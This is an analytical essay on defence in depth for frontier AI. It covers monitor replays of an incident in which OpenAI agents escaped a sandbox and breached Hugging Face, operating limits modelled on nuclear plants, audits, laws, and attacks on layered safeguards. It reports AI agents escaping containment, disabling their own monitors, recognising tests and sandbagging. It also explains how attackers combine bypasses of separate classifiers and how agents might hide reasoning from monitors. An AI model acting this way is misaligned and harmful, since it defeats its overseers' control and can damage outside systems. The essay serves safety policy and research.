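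**Replaying an incident** tests current safeguards on a real event. In a July 2026 test, OpenAI used new safeguards while replaying a small set of internal environments in which a model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

OpenAI later ran its expanded monitors on the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. Business Today reports that the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. If staff had then taken two and a half hours to stop the agents, as they did in September, they would still have stopped them more than 27 hours before the breach.

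That is a good result, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has been published. OpenAI also already knew what had happened when it ran the test, and a monitor that catches a known attack may miss a new one. A monitor that would catch only half of such attacks has a 50% chance of passing a test on one of them.

A recording also can't react to the monitor. The agents in July had no misalignment monitor to avoid, whereas agents that know about one might hide their reasoning or spread their actions over a longer time. The number of agents may also have made the test easier. A monitor that flagged each misbehaving agent only 1% of the time would almost always miss one acting alone, but it would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one out of 100, assuming the chances were independent.

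The September escape is better evidence on both points, because the monitors caught one agent in a live run that nobody had planned as a test. But neither case shows how staff would respond next time. A replay measures how soon an alert would have gone out, and in June OpenAI's staff received an alert but let the evaluation continue.

### What independence costs

Independent monitors need more compute because they can't reuse each other's work. Anthropic tested how well detectors that reuse a model's internal activity could catch attempts to get around the model's restrictions. A detector made by retraining only the model's final layer did better than a separate classifier a quarter of the model's size. A simple probe did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size and needed almost no extra compute.

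A classifier a quarter of the protected model's size needs roughly a quarter of its compute per token. Matching the retrained layer with a separate classifier would therefore add more than 25% to a developer's computing costs, for a check that is no better when tested alone. The separate classifier would do better only when the protected model's internal activity is misleading. Anthropic cautions that its detectors still need testing against attackers who adapt to them.

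Some kinds of separation take far fewer resources than others. Hiding the chain of thought from graders takes little or no extra compute. Moving the off switch out of research jobs is mostly one-time engineering work, although somebody has to maintain the separate switch. A second monitor, by contrast, uses compute for as long as it runs.

Separate teams also take staff away from other work. 卜 reports that OpenAI's guidance calls for another team member to write a dissent report, in which they look for flaws in a training run's safety case and separately assess the risk. The people training the model then have to respond. A useful dissenter has to understand the run without being too invested in it, and few people may fit that description.

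Keeping layers independent can also require teams to share less of what they know, which weakens each layer. Suppose two teams work separately and build monitors that each miss 10% of harmful acts. If the misses are independent, 1% of harmful acts get past both monitors. If the teams instead share everything they learn about attacks, each monitor might miss only 6%, but the monitors would tend to miss the same acts. Sharing improves overall protection only if the second monitor misses less than about 17% of what gets past the first, because 17% of 6% is about 1%.

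Withholding knowledge about a live incident is much harder to justify, since OpenAI's response in July failed partly because information was scattered. A company can separate the teams that build two monitors and still send both monitors' alerts to the same people, though both then depend on whoever is on call.

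## What can keep expensive safeguards in force?

Even well-separated layers stop working once a company stops paying for them. Nuclear regulators address this by making it expensive to run a reactor while a safety system is out of order. AI companies face no requirement as strict. Their internal rules, the accord they signed and most of the laws that bind them focus more on plans and reports than on whether a particular monitor is currently working.

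### Operating limits in nuclear plants

Every American nuclear plant's license includes technical specifications that list the equipment that must work while the reactor is running, how often staff must test it, and how long it may be out of service. Engineers call each of these requirements a limiting condition for operation. When a plant fails to meet one, federal rules require its operator to shut the reactor down or follow the remedy in the specifications.

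A nuclear reactor, for example, usually has two emergency diesel generators to power the cooling pumps if the plant loses its connection to the grid. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors, an operator with one generator out of order has 72 hours to repair it. Within an hour, and every eight hours after that, staff must check that the power lines from outside work. Within 24 hours, they must either establish that the other generator doesn't have the same fault or start it to see whether it works. If both generators are out of order, the operator has two hours to get one back. An operator who misses the deadline has six hours to stop the reactor and 36 hours to bring it to a cold shutdown. Some plants have longer limits, typically because they have extra backup power.

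A 1,000-megawatt plant that sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour loses about $960,000 in sales each day it is shut down. Normally, putting off a repair saves money immediately and adds a risk that nobody sees. The operating limit reverses this incentive, because leaving the generator broken for more than 72 hours costs far more than repairing it. Managers also don't have to estimate the extra risk under pressure to keep running, because engineers and regulators set the deadline in advance.

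The limit still depends on a regulator willing to enforce shutdowns. In 2001 the commission asked some operators to inspect the lids of their reactor vessels for cracks by the end of the year. The owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio wanted to wait for its next refueling stop, and the commission let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin lining to hold the pressure. The commission's inspector general concluded that the commission had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

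An AI equivalent might require monitors to examine at least 99% of an agent's actions in a frontier training run. If coverage fell below that, staff would have 15 minutes to check that the network barrier hadn't failed for the same reason, and two hours to restore the monitors or pause the run. These numbers are invented, but 72 hours would clearly be too long, since in July OpenAI's agents took just over 30 hours to get from their sandbox into Hugging Face's systems.

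Nuclear plants generally can't start up with required equipment out of service. A similar rule would have stopped OpenAI from starting the July evaluations without its misalignment monitors. Monitors would also need regular tests, just as plants test their diesel generators by starting them about once a month. Otherwise a drop in coverage could go unnoticed for months, like the gap in OpenAI's monitoring of its coding traffic.

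OpenAI already has one limit of this kind. The models that Control Room covers can't run without it, so its permitted outage is zero.

### Gates inside the company

An AI company could write operating limits into its safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces this practice to safety-critical industries. A safety case must name the safeguards it relies on. If one of them stops working, the case no longer holds, and the work it justified should stop. OpenAI followed this logic when it stopped work after the network escape in September.

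OpenAI's guidance from later that month recommends safety cases for reinforcement learning, but The Indian Express reports that the company calls them an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected behavior. The guidance doesn't cover the use of a finished model, inside the company or outside it. Where OpenAI does use a safety case, its own staff write it, judge it and decide whether to stop. A failed case delays the run, which is expensive enough to matter but also gives the company a reason to judge its own case generously.

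Directors are further removed from the daily operation of the safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, provides for a review at least every 12 months. OpenAI presents material changes to the safety committee of its foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days. These directors would hear about a material change to the framework, but not necessarily about a monitor that was off for a weekend. The framework lists many kinds of safeguards but sets no minimum detection rate or maximum outage length for any of them.

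One passage in OpenAI's framework comes closer to an operating limit. Before OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risks, it has to record why they are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. A company could list "the monitor is down" as one of those conditions and attach a deadline to it, but the framework doesn't require this.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

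Staff may find it hard to stop a run that their colleagues need. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. His precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

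Anthropic has started giving outside evaluators access to its internal work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may question these in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

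Embedded evaluators can assess individual safeguards by testing them. In March 2026 METR described how one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. Such testing can show whether a monitor detects anything, while a review of a company's report provides less evidence of this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the Anthropic report it assessed relied heavily on non-public evidence, only some of which METR had seen. METR couldn't order Anthropic to stop anything in either case. An evaluator's only sanction is to publish, and a company that dislikes the result can decline to renew the arrangement.

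This dependence is the main objection to outside audits. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and CNA reports that both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more open. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic directly pays Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody with other significant business at a lab should do this work. Even METR, which accepts no payment for its risk assessments, needs the companies to grant it access.

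Changing who appoints auditors can make audits much more reliable. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in an experiment, published in 2013, with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things together, so it doesn't show which mattered most. American nuclear plants pay fees that fund their regulator, but they can't choose their inspectors.

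Independent evaluators can still have more material than they can review. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with what they receive. Krell's firm sells security services, but the July investigation supports his point, since METR and Redwood had to rely on one of the models involved to read most of the transcripts. Operating limits would make the evaluators' job easier, because checking a log of outages against a list of deadlines takes much less time than judging whether a company is safe.

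### The White House accord and the laws

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They promised internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor, but the accord is voluntary and carries no legal penalty. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed the accord but warned that even one company breaking its promises could put the public at risk. Whether the accord applies to individual safeguards depends on what each company lets its auditor examine.

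The laws add penalties:

| Law | Who checks | What can trigger action | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office | Breaking the act's duties, or signs of a serious risk from a model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more |
| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general | Missing or false reports, or breaking the company's own published framework | $1 million per violation |
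| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A new state office, with the attorney general bringing cases | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The EU act has the most force. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models. It can test a model itself, demand specific safeguards and, if necessary, order the company to withdraw the model from the European market. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which requires a safety framework, a report on each model and reports of serious incidents. But the Commission usually learns about a safeguard from the company's documents. The act also focuses on models that companies put on the market, whereas the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release.

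SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. It also requires them to follow the frameworks they publish. If a framework promises to monitor every training run, leaving one unmonitored breaks the law. But this gives a company a reason to promise little. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and worries that companies will write one document for the law and another "for real". A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 therefore makes it harder to weaken a written promise quietly, but a company can drop a safeguard without notice if its framework never mentioned it.

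The fines are small next to the cost of some safeguards. Suppose monitoring costs a company $200 million a year (an invented figure). A $1 million fine wouldn't justify keeping the monitoring, even if the company were certain to get caught. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the EU's highest fine would be $600 million, so the monitoring would be worth its cost if dropping it carried more than a one in three chance of paying that fine. The company would also weigh the possible bad publicity and lawsuits after an accident. Under an operating limit, the company doesn't have to estimate these odds, because the cost begins as soon as the deadline passes.

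Illinois' SB 315 goes further than the other state laws by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. A monitor could break and stay broken for months before the next audit, so annual audits work best if the company must record every outage. In California, an early version of AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors where people could report misconduct by auditors, and an early version of SB 813 proposed state-approved private bodies to certify developers' safety practices.

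A federal law could replace much of this. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a national framework that would preempt, or override, state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes the proposal for specifying preemption in far more detail than the capability thresholds, the measurement methods or the institutions that would carry out assessments. If Congress enacted preemption first, companies could lose their state duties before anyone had worked out the federal ones. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with it.

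### Making rivals bear the same cost

A company can accept each of these measures more easily if its competitors face it too, because a shared requirement removes some of the pressure that the race models describe. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). They did not propose a speed or a penalty.

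Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes three ways governments can pace AI development. They can limit inputs such as computing power, require a company to meet safety standards before it continues, or limit how much progress it may make at a time. He thinks input limits are popular because they are easy to measure, but that companies could easily game them. Only the safety standards give a company a direct reason to maintain its safeguards, because improving them lets it move faster.

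Amodei has proposed versions of the second and third. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for mandatory outside testing of powerful models and a government power to block their release, modeled on aircraft regulation. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally. Regulators could stop training as well as release. These rules would have covered OpenAI's research model in July.

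The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work, and a regulator could extend the wait. Under the pacing principle, regulators could block a model that passes a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safeguards. This resembles an operating limit, but Amodei doesn't suggest any thresholds, and a rule about progress in safeguards wouldn't necessarily stop a company from switching off an existing safeguard for a week. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Diario TI describes the company's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

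OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and show that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior. OpenAI said its September pause had hurt it competitively, and gave this as a reason for common standards.

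OpenAI wants to set the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Perplexity is useful because a developer can track it throughout training. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who proposed such limits on 22 November, concedes that it is hard to compare between labs and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from the company's internal code.

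The OpenAI proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. It relies on an agreement between labs, while Amodei wants a law. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may also break antitrust law. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

By early December 2026, neither proposal had become law. In *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, do Rosario (2026) expects renewed debate after the Democrats' midterm victories, and a possible clash with Trump, who opposes broad restrictions. Some lawmakers think pacing is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

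### Useless layers, smaller companies and borders

Fixed requirements can preserve safeguards that are no longer useful. In June, Amodei explained that Anthropic had at first supported only transparency laws because rules written before the risks were clear might have created pointless duties and missed the real dangers. For example, if a rule in early 2025 had required separate classifiers for prompts and answers, it would have blocked Anthropic's switch to its much cheaper probe and classifier.

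Regulators can reduce this problem by specifying what a safeguard must achieve, such as catching 95% of the harmful requests in a test, and letting companies choose the method. They also need to test the layers together. Otherwise a company could replace an independent monitor with a copy of its other monitor, and both would pass their separate tests. Nuclear plant operators can apply to change their plants' technical specifications. The process is slow, but the operator must show that the change is safe.

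Another worry is that large companies can afford these rules and smaller ones can't. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, as saying that such rules would let the leading labs shut out everyone behind them. Le Pogam has an obvious interest in lighter rules, but the concern is reasonable, since a $20 million audit would take 4% of a company's revenue if it earns $500 million and 0.04% if it earns $50 billion. SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Amodei would exempt smaller companies too. These exemptions protect startups but not the smaller frontier labs. Monitoring puts smaller companies at less of a disadvantage than audits do, because its cost rises with the amount of work a company monitors.

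National rules also apply only within a country's borders. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says American frontier labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a company developed two much more capable models in a year and waited 90 days after each, the delays could use up a six-month lead. That is a worst case, since other research would continue during the wait and Chinese developers might slow down too.

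Amodei's answer is to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off its remote access to data centers. Lifland and colleagues add that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to copy and fewer advances to steal. The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American models, and it would shrink as they caught up.

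The threat of foreign competition is a stronger argument against long waiting periods than against operating limits. For example, a two-hour limit on monitor outages delays a company very little as long as its monitors work.

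## Where does layered-safety reasoning from other engineering fail for AI?

Layered safety in reactors and chemical plants depends on several assumptions, each of which holds less well for AI. For example, a regulator can allow a nuclear plant 72 hours to repair a diesel generator because engineers know roughly how often such generators fail, and because nothing inside the reactor will try to exploit the missing one. The assumption that failure rates are known holds least well for AI. Much of the other reasoning still applies, partly because people who defend buildings and computer networks have long worked without these assumptions.

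### Hazards that search for gaps

Heat, pressure and corrosion don't adapt to a reactor's barriers, so holes in several layers line up only by chance, and an average failure rate describes the danger fairly well. That rate is a poorer guide for AI safeguards because people and capable models search for holes in them. Their chance of success depends on how many attempts they get and how much they learn from each one.

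The best public numbers are for prompt injection. Anthropic says attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on one attempt and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance, at least one of 100 would succeed 9.5% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), so the adaptive attackers seem to have done worse than 100 independent attempts would. Rounding could explain the whole difference, though, because a true rate of 0.055% also rounds to 0.1% and would give 5.4% after 100 independent attempts.

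Rounding can't explain the results for other Claude models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for very strong attacks on that model. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results for two later models, and VentureBeat reports on Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. The tests differ, so the table compares each model's result only with what independent attempts would have produced:

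| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Reported success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

A likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so an attack that has failed several times will probably keep failing. This is the same hard-case effect, but here it helps the defender. Learning may still have raised the attackers' success while differences between scenarios lowered it. The totals can't separate these two effects, so they don't show that adapting is useless.

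Multiplying the layers' per-attempt failure rates still understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. A developer who multiplies Opus 4.7's 0.1% attack success rate by a second layer's 10% miss rate expects one success in 10,000. But with 100 tries, the attacker has about a 5.5% chance of getting past the model, which makes the chance of getting past both layers about one in 180. The second layer might notice the failed attempts, but an attacker with their own account for the same model can test attacks there and send the victim only one that works.

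The nuclear industry doesn't rely on component failure rates to plan for saboteurs either. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission specifies what kind of attacking force a plant must be able to defeat, and it stages mock attacks at each plant at least once every three years. AI developers can do something similar by stating how many attempts, how much time and what access they expect an attacker to have, as Anthropic has begun to do with its figure for 100 attempts.

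### Safeguards the model can change

A reactor's fuel can't rewire the shutdown system, but people can. Operators at Chernobyl had disabled several safety systems before the 1986 explosion. A plant's owner can use locks and permits to keep staff away from the equipment. In an AI company, however, AI agents now do much of the work that staff used to do. Anthropic writes that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have rejected outright a year earlier.

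In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents doing ordinary coding work had weakened its monitoring. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI didn't yet know whether the agents had followed instructions overzealously or tended to evade monitoring. Although the cause matters for training the next model, the agents' access matters more for layering, because a monitor isn't independent of an agent that can edit it, whatever the agent's reasons.

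Developers can respond by putting the safeguard out of the agent's reach, as OpenAI has done with Control Room. Some evidence also suggests that models rarely interfere with safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that monitors found attempts to get around classifiers or network restrictions, or to reach a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions they checked. The attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task, and the monitors found no evasion of oversight. But a rate just under 0.01% would still mean almost 10,000 attempts in every 100 million completions, and these figures exclude any evasions the monitors missed.

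A safeguard that can grant exceptions needs particular care. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it. A persuasive injected prompt or a tired user can lead that process to run something outside the sandbox. The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside its virtual machine, so no outside process could make an exception. Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop out of the virtual machine because any failure at startup made the product unusable. The code the agent runs stays inside, and Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal.

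Investigating an AI incident can spread the hazard, because AI agents may read the malicious prompt that investigators share. Chemical engineers don't face this problem when they discuss a toxic gas. After the credentials exercise in February, Anthropic's staff shared the malicious prompt on the company's Slack, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The staff then added a marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

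### Failure rates that change with each model

Nuclear engineers can estimate how often generators fail because they test many of them and the design changes slowly. Testing two generators at each of 90 reactors once a month would produce more than 2,000 results a year, and most of the same generators would still be in use the next year.

AI models change much faster than most engineered systems. Anthropic published its system card for Opus 5 57 days after the one for Opus 4.8. A newer model may also be worse in some respects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that the model was better aligned than Opus 4.7 on most measures but somewhat more vulnerable to prompt injection. The safeguards around the model closed that gap in practice, which supports having more than one layer. Opus 5 was then much better at resisting prompt injection.

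Failure rates measured on GPT-5.6 Sol would have been wrong for two safeguards on OpenAI's newer model, Astra: training became more reliable and monitoring less so. OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. But the tests also indicated that models of Astra's class could evade chain-of-thought monitors, mostly when testers had told them to try.

How often attacks succeed also depends on the setting. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. In the graphical interface, the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and still 57.1% with them.

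AI developers have one advantage over nuclear engineers because they can run thousands of attacks on a new model before releasing it. In a browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with an older set of safeguards and 1.4% with a newer set. The old safeguards missed about 95% of what got past the model, and the new ones about 18%. These are rough estimates, because the attacker may have used different attacks against each setup. Even so, it would have been badly wrong to assume that the old safeguards cut risk tenfold.

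The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against browser agents running Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. With 95% confidence, this rules out a success rate above 2.3% for similar scenarios and attacks, but it rules out little for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### Tests that a model can recognize

A pump works in its monthly test much as it would in an emergency, but a model may behave differently if it recognizes that researchers are testing it. Volkswagen created a similar problem in conventional engineering when it programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that program on purpose, whereas a model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it.

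This makes impressive results hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how the company and the research group Apollo Research trained two models to read and reason about written rules against scheming before acting. After this training, the rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task, fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. OpenAI warned that the models might have done better partly because they had become better at recognizing tests, so the drop is weaker evidence of success than a similar drop in a pump's failure rate would be.

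Developers can count how often a model's reasoning mentions that it might be in a test, and Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 did this significantly more than earlier models. But the count may be too low, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 sometimes recognizes a test without saying so. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes a similar finding about that model, although he agrees with Anthropic that test recognition hadn't distorted the results much by then. A model could also do badly on purpose to hide its capabilities. Transformer quotes OpenAI's system card for Astra, which says that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

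One response is to interfere with a model's ability to recognize tests. Anthropic has tried this with Opus 4.8 by suppressing the internal activity that represents awareness of a test. Another is to monitor real use, as the researchers did with Volkswagen's cars. Real use also provides far more cases, which makes rare misbehavior easier to detect. A model that misbehaved once in 100,000 tasks would pass a test of 1,000 tasks 99% of the time, even if it behaved no differently during tests.

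A model's ability to recognize tests is less of a problem when testing barriers. Testers can order the model to break out of a sandbox, and a network rule blocks a connection whether or not the model believes the attempt is real. The result is misleading only if the model doesn't try as hard as it can.

### Copies that share every flaw

Two pumps of the same design can share a defect, but they wear at different rates and different people maintain them, so they usually fail at different times. One exception came in 2011, when a single tsunami knocked out backup power for several reactors at Fukushima, and three of them melted down.

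Copies of an AI model have identical weights and therefore the same flaws, so a prompt that defeats one copy will probably defeat the others. Even models from different companies share many errors. Copies can still behave differently, because a model's output is partly random and each copy has its own task and history. In July, a few of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, although most of the others were copies of the same model.

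Similarity among attackers can help the defender, as Lohn (2019) shows for computer networks in *Defense in Depth*. If one attacker fails against a set of defenses, another who works the same way will probably fail too. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of getting past a barrier. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63% if their attempts are independent, but 1% if they all do exactly the same thing.

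This advantage shrinks when agents divide up the work and exchange their results. Lohn (2025) later modeled AI cyberattacks in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* and assumed that separate attackers wouldn't share what they learned, for fear that defenders were listening. In July, OpenAI's agents did share what they learned, so that assumption fails for the best-documented group of misbehaving agents.

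Shared flaws have one practical benefit. A developer who fixes a model can replace every copy it runs, while the owner of 1,000 pumps has to repair each one.

### Can an opponent make the layers fail together?

Some critics think these differences make it misleading to analyze correlations between safeguards at all. Correlations measured on ordinary failures show how often the layers fail together by accident, but an intelligent opponent looks for an action that gets past all of them, even if that rarely happens by chance.

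OscarD (2025) argues in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* that a strong enough attacker may get past any number of weak layers with little extra effort. No collection of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs would stop a state that has discovered flaws nobody else knows about, so a defender may do better with one very secure layer. Extra layers also make a system more complex, which gives the attacker more to exploit and makes mistakes in the safety argument harder to find.

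An attacker who can learn from failed attempts needs far fewer of them to defeat layered safeguards. Suppose four independent layers each miss 10% of attacks. An attacker who tries attacks at random needs about 10,000 attempts to get one past all four layers. Now suppose the attacker can see which layer stopped each attempt, keep whatever worked, and combine the four solutions into a single attack. Each layer then takes about ten attempts to defeat, and the total is only about 40 because the attempts for each layer add instead of multiplying.

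In 2025, researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, protected a language model with one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Together, the classifiers stopped every conventional attack the researchers tried on a set of requests for help causing catastrophic harm. They then developed attacks on the separate parts and combined them into one that succeeded 71% of the time.

The critics are right that a low correlation on ordinary cases doesn't prove that layers are independent against an attacker. But the fall from 10,000 attempts to 40 depends on conditions that a developer can change. The developer can return the same refusal whichever layer blocked the request, repair a layer as soon as someone breaks it, and choose layers whose weaknesses are hard to combine, such as a classifier and a network rule. Correlations between layers are still worth measuring, provided the tester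 lets the attacker adapt to the whole system.

### Delay, warning and uncertainty

Security engineers have long used layers against intelligent opponents. EBSCO's *Defense in depth (computing)* traces the practice to the military and explains that layers are meant to slow an attack down so that defenders can notice and respond. Unlike a reactor's containment building, which has to hold, a security layer can be useful even if it is breached, as long as somebody raises the alarm first.

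Lohn calls these two strategies blockade and delay. In a blockade, at least one layer has to stop each attacker. With n independent layers that each fail with probability p, and N independent attackers, the chance that somebody gets through is

1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

If ten weak layers each fail 43% of the time, five attackers have a 0.1% chance that at least one gets through all ten. With 25 such layers, a million attackers would have no better chance, so 15 more layers offset a 200,000-fold increase in attackers. This is encouraging for anyone worried about huge numbers of AI attackers, but it assumes that the layers fail independently. Lohn's earlier paper shows that adding layers compensates less for their weakness as they become more alike.

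In a delay strategy, every layer may eventually fail, but the defender keeps finding and repairing the broken ones. Under Lohn's simplest rule, the number of layers must exceed the time the defender takes to find and repair a broken layer divided by the time the attacker takes to break one. Responding faster can therefore help far more than adding layers. In September 2026, OpenAI took about 15 minutes to flag the network escape and another two and a half hours to stop the run. At that speed, it would need 17 layers against an agent that breaks one every ten minutes. If an automatic stop had worked within 35 seconds of the alert, two would have been enough.

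Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so that once they break a layer they can defeat it every time. In his example there are 15 layers, each takes 20 attempts on average to break, and the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each attempt. He calculates a less than 5% chance that any of 100,000 such attackers would get through undetected. But he assumes that every attacker needs the average number of attempts. Some will need far fewer, which makes it much more likely that at least one of the 100,000 gets through. If the number of attempts varies randomly, this happens about 99% of the time, and the defender needs 22 layers to bring it below 5%. Lohn's broader conclusion still holds, because doubling the number of attackers requires only about one more layer.

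Beren, an AI safety blogger, accepts that a powerful misaligned system might break all its safeguards at once, but points out that it wouldn't know exactly which ones it faced and would risk setting off an alarm by finding out. Some safeguards also limit the computing power or memory the system can use against the others. The system's uncertainty is a reasonable argument for keeping some details of a safeguard secret, but secrecy conflicts with letting outsiders check it. Beren's argument also assumes that people stop the work when an alarm goes off, but they didn't at OpenAI in June 2026.

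*Defense in Depth*, a computer security paper published by the certification body GIAC, calls layering an impractical strategy that, as practiced, leaves organizations more vulnerable. It cites successful attacks on the security company RSA, the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton and the US military. These cases show that layered defenses can fail, but not that fewer layers would have done better, because a list of successful attacks leaves out the attacks that the layers stopped.

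### Accidents in which no layer breaks

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 27-program experiment with John Knight, thinks that picturing an accident as a chain of broken barriers is misleading even in conventional engineering. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that many accidents happen even though every component works as specified. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Most likely, the landing legs produced brief signals as they unfolded, and the software interpreted these as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. A second copy of the software would have done the same.

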